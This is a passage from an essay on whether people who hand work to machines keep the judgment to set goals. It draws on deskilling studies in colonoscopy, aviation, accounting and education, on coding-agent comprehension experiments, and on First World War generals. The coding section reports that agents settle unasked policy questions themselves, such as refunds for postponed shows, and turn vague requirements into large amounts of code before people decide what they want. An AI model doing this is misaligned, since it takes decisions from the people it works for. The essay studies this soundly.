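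Ribeiro and Lima (2016) objected that nobody has been shown to gain this expertise through talk alone, since Collins himself had visited the laboratories. Collins and Evans reply that seeing the work speeds up learning but isn't necessary. Their most useful example involves Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who believed that stray light bouncing off the inside of the beam tube was causing unexplained noise in TAMA, a detector in Tokyo. He changed his mind when Collins told him that people at TAMA could shake the tube without affecting the output, which Collins had learned from a host there. Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had done so himself.

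This counts against the strong form of premise 3, because conversation alone was enough to convey a fact about one machine in Tokyo and change a manager's mind. The conversation worked only because Sanders already understood what the shaking would show, but he could have learned that by talking too. Premise 2 therefore needs to allow for long contact with people who do the work, as well as for doing it oneself. A goal-setter who no longer does the work, or never did, may lose little judgment if she keeps up that contact.

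Written reports are a poor substitute for talking to the people who do the work. Collins warns that readers of a clear account of the physics may feel they know as much as he does when they don't. In 1996, Joseph Weber, who had earlier claimed to detect gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it. Nothing in the journals showed that the field had dismissed the paper, but someone who talked to the physicists would have known.

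Collins and Evans also suggest that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without continued contact, though they say this still needs testing. It also requires that somebody still does the work, because a community that no longer plays tennis will eventually have no one who can talk about it properly. Acquiring the expertise takes a long time. Collins had spent nearly ten years among the physicists when he passed his test, longer than many executives stay in one job.

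## How much skill and judgment do professionals lose when a machine does the work?

Premise 4 is that people who stop doing the work lose their understanding of it. Researchers have tested parts of this, usually by taking a machine away from people who are used to it and testing how well they work without it. Most of these studies measure manual skill, such as keeping an aircraft on course, or diagnosis, which is working out what is happening and what has gone wrong. Deciding what the work should achieve is a different ability, and someone might keep it while losing much of the other two.

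### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths in the video. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced a tool of this kind at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 1,443 examinations were done by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell at all four centres, and the overall rate fell from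 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought the heavier workload might explain the drop in detection, because tired or hurried doctors find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients also differed and that the study had no record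 of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found the odds of detection 31% lower after the centres introduced the tool, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which could happen if their rates that autumn were high by chance.

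One of the study's figures makes deskilling a less certain explanation. The doctors' detection rate was 25.3% with the tool on, lower than the 28.4% before they had it. They may have become so inattentive that the tool couldn't make up for it. But adenomas may have been rarer among that winter's patients, or harder to find in a crowded schedule, which would have lowered the rate with the tool on or off. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

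Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and Osmani doubted that they could lose skill in three months. He thought they might just have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062), but nobody measured whether they had got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to their critics, described their work as generating a hypothesis for proper trials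 to test.

For a while, their study was the only direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study that had measured deskilling among clinicians.

### Does the loss last?

Longer studies are more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors (the figure is from the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed a detection tool in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

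The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result but noted that the study covered one centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the tool. Doctors also tend to improve over three years, so ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports more worrying results. Doctors in the rooms without the tool found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, and their detection rate for invasive cancer was more than double the rate in the rooms with it. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial growths of 1 to 5 mm and away from dangerous ones. The researchers matched the patients in the two groups but did not assign them at random, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

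If the letter is right, the problem concerns how doctors perform with the tool on, so it is not deskilling, but it still matters to whoever sets their goals. The detection rate became a measure of quality because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, and doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop cancer. A tool that marks tiny growths can raise the rate without anyone inspecting more thoroughly. The United States now has a target of 35%, according to Zhou. A hospital manager who holds doctors to that target needs to know that the rate may mean something different once they have the tool. She is more likely to learn this from a doctor who has worked with and without it than from the rate itself.

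In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so the tool made little difference during or after use. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then back to 36.3% without it. But three of the seven, who had all started with below-average rates, did few examinations in the last phase, which pushed the group's figure up. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained. The less experienced doctors lost no skill by using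 the tool, but learned little from it.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish result might be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This would fit Osmani's suggestion that the Polish doctors had changed their habits, since a habit can change back quickly. But the trial was too small to settle this. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a 24% reduction in the odds of detection, from a rate of 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

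### Hand skill and reasoning in pilots

Spotting a growth on a screen takes an instant, but flying an airliner requires both manual skill and a long chain of reasoning, so it gives a better idea of which of the two is more likely to fade.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They held their speed less well, but Casner and colleagues considered their hand-flying skills largely intact.

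The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum height, and seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway has to break off the landing. Only one pilot made no significant errors. They could still work the equipment, but they did not regularly check where they were and what had to happen next, which the flight computer normally did for them.

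The pilots also diagnosed faults unevenly. When the researchers made the altimeter lag behind the true height, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off four times or more.

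The researchers had not tested the pilots before they flew with automation, so they had to infer the loss from what the pilots had once learned. In an older experiment that supports them, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

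Airline pilots, unlike the pilots Mengelkoch studied, fly constantly, and following what the flight computer is doing might be enough to keep their reasoning skills in practice. To test this, Casner and colleagues asked airline pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the computer on and 5% with it off. Those whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills better, but pilots who daydream in the cockpit might navigate badly even without years of automation.

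These results are awkward for anyone who hopes that people can delegate the manual part of a task and stay good at the thinking. The pilots' manual skills had held up better than their thinking skills. They all still knew that they had to reach the runway at Memphis, keep to their assigned altitude and avoid a stall, but they had become worse at reasoning out how to do so.

That reasoning also helps people judge whether a plan makes sense. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, Volz and Dorneich (2020) interviewed six pilots about planning a flight, which means working out the route, time and fuel. The pilots were happy to let software do the exact calculations, but they thought it vital to learn to do them by hand first. Doing so had taught them to estimate the answer roughly and to notice when a figure looked wrong. Someone who sets an airline's fuel budget needs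 much the same ability, even if she never plans a flight.

Volz and Dorneich taught 46 students with no experience of aviation to plan flights by hand. The students did the task five times, two weeks apart, and everyone worked by hand the first and last time. In between, one group kept working by hand, another used software, and a third alternated. On the last attempt, the students who had used only software in between had got worse by the most and found the work hardest, while those who had always worked by hand did best on both measures. Using the software had not given students the practice they needed. But they had only just learned the task, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily people lose a new skill than of what happens to pilots with decades of experience.

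### Understanding less while watching

People who watch automation instead of acting can also lose their grasp of a situation within a single session, long before they forget a skill. They also recover more slowly when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make a series of navigation decisions with an expert system, and varied how much of each decision the system made. When the system decided everything, people could still report the facts on the screen, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for the task. They also took longer to decide after the system failed. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because people had shifted from working through the information to passively receiving it.

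The distinction between perceiving facts and comprehending them matters for a supervisor who relies on reports to set goals. She may recite last month's figures correctly, and so appear well informed, without knowing which of them should worry her.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. When automation took over more of a task, performance was better while the automation worked, but people tended to do worse when it failed. This harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. People who only set goals have usually delegated both steps. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a manager who has software summarise the options and then picks one herself should understand more than a manager who lets the software pick.

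Automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance when it fails, and this trade-off may not hold for experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. They argue that results from simple tasks and inexperienced participants may not apply to professionals who know a complicated plant well. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator study had not properly tested their claim. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a failure of the automation, but years of experience may still protect people. If so, Bainbridge's first generation of operators, who had run the plant by hand, would be much safer supervisors than their successors.

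### A loss that nobody noticed

All these experiments tested people in situations where a loss of skill would show, but in ordinary work it may go unnoticed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm whose software had for years done the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The accountants remained responsible for the results. When the firm stopped using the software, they found that they no longer knew how to do the work properly.

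Neither the accountants nor their managers had foreseen this loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a circle in which the accountants relied on the software, became complacent, and paid less attention to what it was doing. They checked its output less and stopped keeping up their own knowledge, which made them more dependent on it. As long as the software got the figures right, the accountants produced the same accounts whether or not they understood them, so their managers saw no difference.

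The case bears on goal-setting in two ways. The accountants had lost some understanding of the work they were answerable for, as well as speed or accuracy, and they needed that understanding to check the software's output. Their managers had an out-of-date picture of what the accountants could do without the software, though they had not lost a skill of their own. They would have relied on that picture when deciding whether to replace the system or how many accountants to keep. A case study of one firm can't show how common these problems are.

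### People who kept what they learned

Working with a machine can also teach people things. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, with the biggest gains among the newest and least skilled. During occasional outages, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions and not merely copied them. The speedup during outages was greater among agents who had used the assistant for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely.

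The agents who relied on the tool most also seem to have learned the most from it, the reverse of what happened to the accountants. One likely reason is that the agents were still doing the job. They read each suggestion, decided whether it suited the customer, sent or changed it, and immediately saw the customer's response. Bainbridge thought people needed to use their knowledge and get feedback to develop it, and the agents did both dozens of times a day. They would do neither if an AI system dealt with the customer by itself. The study could also measure speed more easily than understanding, and an agent can learn a good phrase for calming an angry customer without learning why the product keeps failing.

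*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two chatbots or with no AI. One was an ordinary chatbot that would give the answer. The other was a tutor, instructed to offer hints written by teachers and withhold the solution. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, and those with the tutor did 127% better. All the students then took an exam without help. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those without AI, so the tutor's design had prevented the harm.

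The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Like the accountants, they had been producing correct answers and mistook this for their own ability. But they had not yet learned the material, so theirs was a case of never-skilling. The Norwegian beginners, who examined every patient themselves while the tool marked possible growths, did not end up worse off. This suggests that newcomers are most at risk when the machine does the whole task, but students and doctors differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

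### Judgment about aims

None of these studies measured how well people choose goals, and in nearly all of them someone else had already chosen the goals. Casner and colleagues assigned the pilots courses, speeds and altitudes, and counted how often the pilots strayed from them. The doctors' job was to find growths, and nobody asked them what a screening programme should try to achieve or how many harmless growths it is worth removing to prevent one cancer. The students had exam questions with correct answers. Fixed goals let researchers score performance but prevent them from observing how people choose goals.

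The findings suggest that targets and priorities are the parts of a goal most at risk. Setting a target requires a sense of what is normal, which Volz and Dorneich's pilots said they had got from doing the calculations, and setting priorities requires the kind of comprehension that fell in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The findings give no comparable reason to think that a doctor who has relied on a detection tool for ten years would care less about preventing cancer. This is an inference from studies of people carrying out tasks, though, and advisers may supply the estimates a goal-setter lacks.

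The effect on goal-setting would be hard to measure directly. A study would have to follow people for years after they stopped doing the work and compare their goals with those of similar people who kept doing it. Similar people would be hard to find, because managers usually leave the shop floor through promotion and so probably differed from their colleagues to begin with. Researchers would also have to distinguish bad goals from good goals badly carried out, and the results of either might take years to appear. No one has yet published such a study, so there is no figure for goal-setting to compare with the 6 points in Poland, and no evidence that the effect is zero.

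## Do developers who direct coding agents still understand their software?

Software is a good field for studying how people become goal-setters, because many developers have made the change within a few years. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and edits software from instructions in ordinary language. Developers who use one still decide what a program should do, but they write much less of it. Researchers can also randomly assign some people to use an agent and others to write the code themselves, which is a fairer test than the before-and-after comparison in the Polish clinics.

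### The theory behind a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that source code is only part of a program, and that the more important part is a theory in its makers' minds. This theory covers what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how to change it. In his view, the theory is lost when the makers leave, even if all the code remains.

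Suppose a theatre's booking program holds a seat for 11 minutes while the customer pays. Anyone can find that number in the code, but only the developer who chose it knows that the bank can take 10 minutes to confirm a payment, so a shorter hold would sell some seats twice. If the theatre's manager asks for a 5-minute hold to speed up sales, that developer can tell her at once why it won't work. A newcomer would probably just change the number. The developer could have written the reason down, but a program contains thousands of such choices, and nobody knows in advance which ones a manager will question.

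Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, took up Naur's idea in a February 2026 blog post about cognitive debt, the growing gap between what a software system does and what the people responsible for it understand. Technical debt, an older term, refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Developers can fix technical debt by tidying the code, but a team with tidy code may still not know why it works as it does. Cognitive debt arises mostly because the system keeps changing and people's understanding of it goes out of date.

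Storey's example is a team of students on her entrepreneurship course who were building a product quickly. By week 7 or 8, they could not make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one anecdote, and the code may have been messy as well. Storey doesn't say how much of it an AI had written, and students in a hurry could probably have had the same problem without AI.

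Some readers told Storey that the real problem was poor engineering, which clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent. In a second post, she agreed in principle but replied that AI makes it so easy to add to a program that even disciplined teams have to hold back for their understanding to keep up.

### Students who built a game

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this kind of understanding in 54 computer science students. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses, played on a 5-by-5 board with two symbols placed per turn. The researchers randomly gave half of them an agent that edited their code directly. The others got a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples by hand.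 Both tools used GPT-4.1.

The students then took two more tests that they had not known about in advance. In the first, they answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the parts shown in each question. In the second, they had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used the chatbot for the second test, so the students who had worked with the agent no longer had it.

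The agent group finished the first version faster and met more of the requirements, but understood it less well. Their scores on the questions were lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. The size of the gap depended on the type of question:

| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
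| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The gap between the groups was widest when participants had to recognise their own code, which the agent group did little better than guessing. This gap matters least for goal-setting, because nobody needs to recognise a snippet to say how a game should work. The agent group was also 23 points behind on knowing what a piece of code is for, which is much closer to Naur's theory.

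The two groups predicted the effect of a change equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who direct an agent still learn how their website behaves. Both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions can't have been trivial. But each student answered at most three, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

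On the extension task, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues think two effects nearly cancelled out. In their statistical model, starting from a better first version raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. The model implies that the agent group would have done worse if both groups had started from equally good code. This part of the analysis is less certain than the rest because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign comprehension. Students who understood their code may also have been better programmers in ways that the background quiz did not measure.

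That quiz, which everyone took at the start, tested knowledge of web programming. In the chatbot group, students who scored higher built better first versions. In the agent group, background made no clear difference to the first version, and the code novices submitted was as accurate as the experts'. But the novices understood their code less well, so a manager could not have told from the finished games which of these students to ask about a proposed change.

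The agent group seemed to know what they had missed, unlike the Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, and across both groups self-ratings tended to match scores. They still preferred the agent. One asked what the point was of learning all this "when the AI can build it out for you".

Agent users who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web programming, so careful reviewing may not have caused the whole difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

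In the experiment, students worked on one small game in a single session, using a model that was more than a year old when the study appeared. Better agents might write clearer code, or they might let people pay even less attention to it. The researchers also wrote the rules of the game, so the students never had to decide what to build.

### Engineers who learned a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin for the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar experiment with working engineers. According to Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers had to build two features with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. Some worked by hand, and the others had an AI assistant that would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow.

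The engineers with the assistant scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The engineers who worked by hand had made more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned to diagnose errors by fixing their own. That explanation fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn. The result is a case of never-skilling, and only weak evidence about what an experienced Trio programmer would lose by delegating.

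Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. But the seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the engineers without AI. They took about 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who delegated everything. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, but there were only two of them. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more than the others anyway.

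### When the gap is cheap

Losing some understanding may be worthwhile if it saves enough time. An experiment by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, lets readers compare the loss with the time saved. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in the first two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participants to find them.

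People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had prompted the model to write, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They therefore learned a good deal about the program by directing the model, though less than they would have by writing it. The model saved them about 10 minutes of programming on average, and they spent only about 30 seconds longer looking for errors in the generated code than in code they had written.

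Given those figures, many people would accept the loss, at least for a program this small. Each program was a single method, a short block of code that does one job, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs. In a program that handles payments, the extra errors they missed could also matter far more than 10 minutes. Oertel and colleagues grant that the test may have measured memory as well as understanding, since participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, compared with 34% in the generated code. They also cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

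### Accepting code nobody can explain

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All of them built AI agents for software engineering, and 18 also used such agents in their daily work. One had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

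Several developers described accepting code they knew they didn't understand. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt he had to keep moving. Another said that you carry on as long as the code runs, but when you later want to restructure it, you have no way to begin. Some hand their bugs back to the agent, though only 54% of respondents in a follow-up survey thought this was effective.

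Unlike the accountants who did not notice their skills fading, these developers saw the risk and chose to take it, so they kept some real control. But the developer who expects a landmine in the code can't say where it is or how much damage it would do, so he can't weigh it properly against the deadline. He is deciding whether to trust the agent in general, and has left the agent to decide what the code does.

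The interviews can't show how common this is. Lyu and colleagues relied on what people told them, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. People who build agents for a living probably also use them more than most developers do.

### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, asked its own staff about the same problem for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. For the rest, they worked alongside Claude and checked the results.

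Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision": checking Claude's work takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do the work than about losing the ability to use AI safely on work that mattered. Another said that people who track down a hard bug by hand read a lot of unrelated code and so learn how the whole system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the bug. A senior engineer was less worried because he mostly used AI when he already knew what the answer should look like. He had learned that through years of programming without AI, just as Bainbridge's first operators had learned by controlling their plants manually.

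Other engineers rejected the worry. One said that AI still made him think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had helped him learn. Another admitted that his skills were fading but said they could come back if he needed them. A third said the idea of getting rusty only makes sense if coding will one day return to how it was before AI. Some compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages.

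If coding never goes back to how it was, people may not need to write code, but they still need to be able to judge it while they are responsible for checking it. The engineer may be right that his skills will return, but he would first have to notice that he needed them.

The survey doesn't show which engineers are right, because nobody tested their skills. It also has a selection bias, since people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply. About half of the respondents answered a general notice in the company's chat channels, the other half were the 31% who replied to direct messages, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that sells the product. Their working habits may also have changed since the survey. Lyu and colleagues cite a company figure that Claude Code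 wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software as of May 2026.

### Requirements and architecture

None of the experiments involved choosing a program's requirements, which state what it should do for its users, or the architecture of a large program, which is how developers divide it into parts and connect them. These choices are the parts of a developer's job closest to goal-setting. Architecture also largely determines which changes will be easy later.

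People can learn much of what they need to set requirements without reading any code. The theatre manager knows from her customers, not from the booking program, that popular shows sell too slowly. Delegation may even give developers more time to think about requirements. Some of Anthropic's engineers said it let them think about the product and its users, and one person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that gathering requirements and coordinating with other teams had always been slower than writing code. Code now takes so little work to produce that some product managers build a demonstration before they write any requirements. That should help them if, as Shankar and colleagues found, people often discover what they want by looking at results.

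But people also discover requirements while writing code. Suppose the manager asks for automatic refunds when the theatre cancels a show. A developer writing this by hand soon has to decide whether to refund the booking fee and what to do about postponed shows. She would probably ask. An agent may settle both questions itself and deliver a working refund system. Lyu and colleagues describe agents turning vague requirements into large amounts of plausible code before developers have decided what they intend. The manager would see refunds going out in the demonstration, but she might not learn that the program had a policy on postponed shows until a customer complained.

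Developers also need to know roughly how much work each change would take before they can decide which to make first. Storey's students had lost this knowledge. An agent can partly make up for this by trying a change quickly, but only if a person or a good set of tests detects what else the change has broken.

Architectural decisions probably depend more on knowing the code. To divide a program differently, a developer has to know what each part is for, and Balepur and colleagues' agent group knew this less well. Their game had only three files, though, so the result is weak evidence at most. The reasons behind a large system's design are often undocumented. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said he has to ask the developer why the code looks the way it does, which a model can't do. If an agent wrote the code, there may be no developer who knows the reasons for its design.

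Engineers at Anthropic mostly kept design for themselves, but they called the boundary between what they kept and what they delegated a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. These figures cover only work done with Claude Code, so they don't measure how much design engineers still did without Claude.

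Longer studies of ordinary workplaces are rare. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, while the average time spent on design had stayed about the same. The share whose main concern about these tools was maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) rose from 3% to 19%.

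These engineers seem to have kept the design work and given up much of the coding that used to inform it. Their growing concern about maintainability fits Storey's account of cognitive debt, but ordinary technical debt would explain it equally well. Vella and Blincoe asked participants for their impressions and did not test their understanding. Most participants were using autocomplete tools and chatbots, because coding agents were only beginning to spread.

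*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that no study it covers can show what happens to developers' comprehension over the years. It might recover when they go back to working without AI, keep falling, or settle at a lower level. The Anthropic engineer who is letting his skills fade is counting on the first outcome.

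## Did First World War generals lose touch with the front?

Coding agents are too new for anyone to know what happens to a generation of supervisors who only set goals, but historians have argued for about a century about the British generals of the First World War. *The Châteaux Generals* (Patton, 2024) separates two charges against them. The first, "lions led by donkeys", is that they were incompetent. The second, château generalship, is that they stayed far behind the line, often in country houses, and so ordered attacks without knowing the conditions their soldiers faced. Only the second is about detachment, and it could be true even of an intelligent general.

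In 1909, the army officer Ernest Swinton published a short story that presented this sort of distance as an ideal. In the story, which Gardner describes in *Telephones, Telegraphs and Automobiles*, a general in "the next great war" spends the day fishing for trout while his staff answer the telephones. In the evening he reads what they have prepared and gives clear orders for the next day.

### The general who wept

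The best-known evidence that generals lost touch with the front is a story about Sir Launcelot Kiggell, chief of staff to Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief. In November 1917, at the end of the four-month battle of Passchendaele in Belgium, Kiggell supposedly drove to the battlefield for the first time. When he saw the mud, he burst into tears and said, "Good God, did we really send men to fight in that?" His companion replied that it was worse further up.

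Moore (2017), in *The General Who Wept*, traces how the story grew. David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister, told it nearly twenty years later in memoirs meant to justify himself, and he did not name the officer. Lloyd George's biographer Frank Owen identified him as Kiggell in 1954, the year Kiggell died. Kiggell left no account of his own. In 1958 Leon Wolff added a date. The novelist Dennis Wheatley told the story about a different general, weeping in a Rolls-Royce. None of the tellers whom Moore quotes claimed to have been in the car, yet Forces News' *Third Ypres* still repeats the scene, qualified only by "apparently".

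Lord Moran, who had been a medical officer at the front, told a version closer to premise 3, that reports cannot replace situated knowledge. In it, a staff officer who already knows every detail of the battle asks about a stream, and someone points to the map and tells him it is a road. A person could study such a map for months without learning that nobody could walk along the road.

Even if Kiggell did weep, overwork may have been part of the reason, since colleagues at headquarters thought he was suffering from it by then. His shock also would not show that nobody had told Haig about the mud, or that Haig would have stopped the attack if he had seen it.

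### Where the telephone line ended

The evidence about how news travelled is much better. Hall's *The British Army, Information Management and the First World War* describes how the army in France grew from 150,000 men in 1914 to more than two million in 1918. No general could watch a force that size fight, so generals depended on the telephone and telegraph.

Telephone lines worked fairly well up to the front trench. By July 1916, signallers were burying cables six feet deep as far forward as battalion headquarters, according to Hall's *Technological Adaptation in a Global Conflict*. Calls from general headquarters (GHQ) that year had an average delay of two minutes to the front line, compared with 20 minutes to London.

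Communication became difficult once soldiers climbed out of the trench. Shells cut any wire they laid behind them. Signal lamps and flags failed in smoke and dust and put the signaller in danger. The trench wireless set that the army introduced in 1916 took six men to carry and could send only Morse code. That left runners, who were slow and often died on the way. A report on the 1915 battle of Neuve Chapelle concluded that a commander could make sure that the plan was sound and the troops knew their tasks, but that he then largely lost control. Hall quotes the historian Gary Sheffield, who calls this the only period in history when high commanders were "mute".

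Suppose a report takes two hours to reach a corps commander, three levels above the fighting battalions, and his order takes two hours to get back. When the order arrives, it is based on information that is four hours old. During the Somme campaign of 1916, one divisional commander complained that orders often reached him two hours or less before his men had to act on them. Another wrote that such delays had more than once caused "futile loss of life".

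More reporting could make the delay worse. One corps's signallers handled 2,980 telegrams and 1,400 despatch-rider messages in the first 24 hours on the Somme. At Messines the following year, the prefix "urgent operation priority" became useless because every officer thought his own message deserved it.

Some of this may have been avoidable. Mike Bullock and Laurence Lyons argue that the high command could have modernised its communications sooner, but Hall replies that they oversimplify the difficulties every army faced.

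### The first day on the Somme

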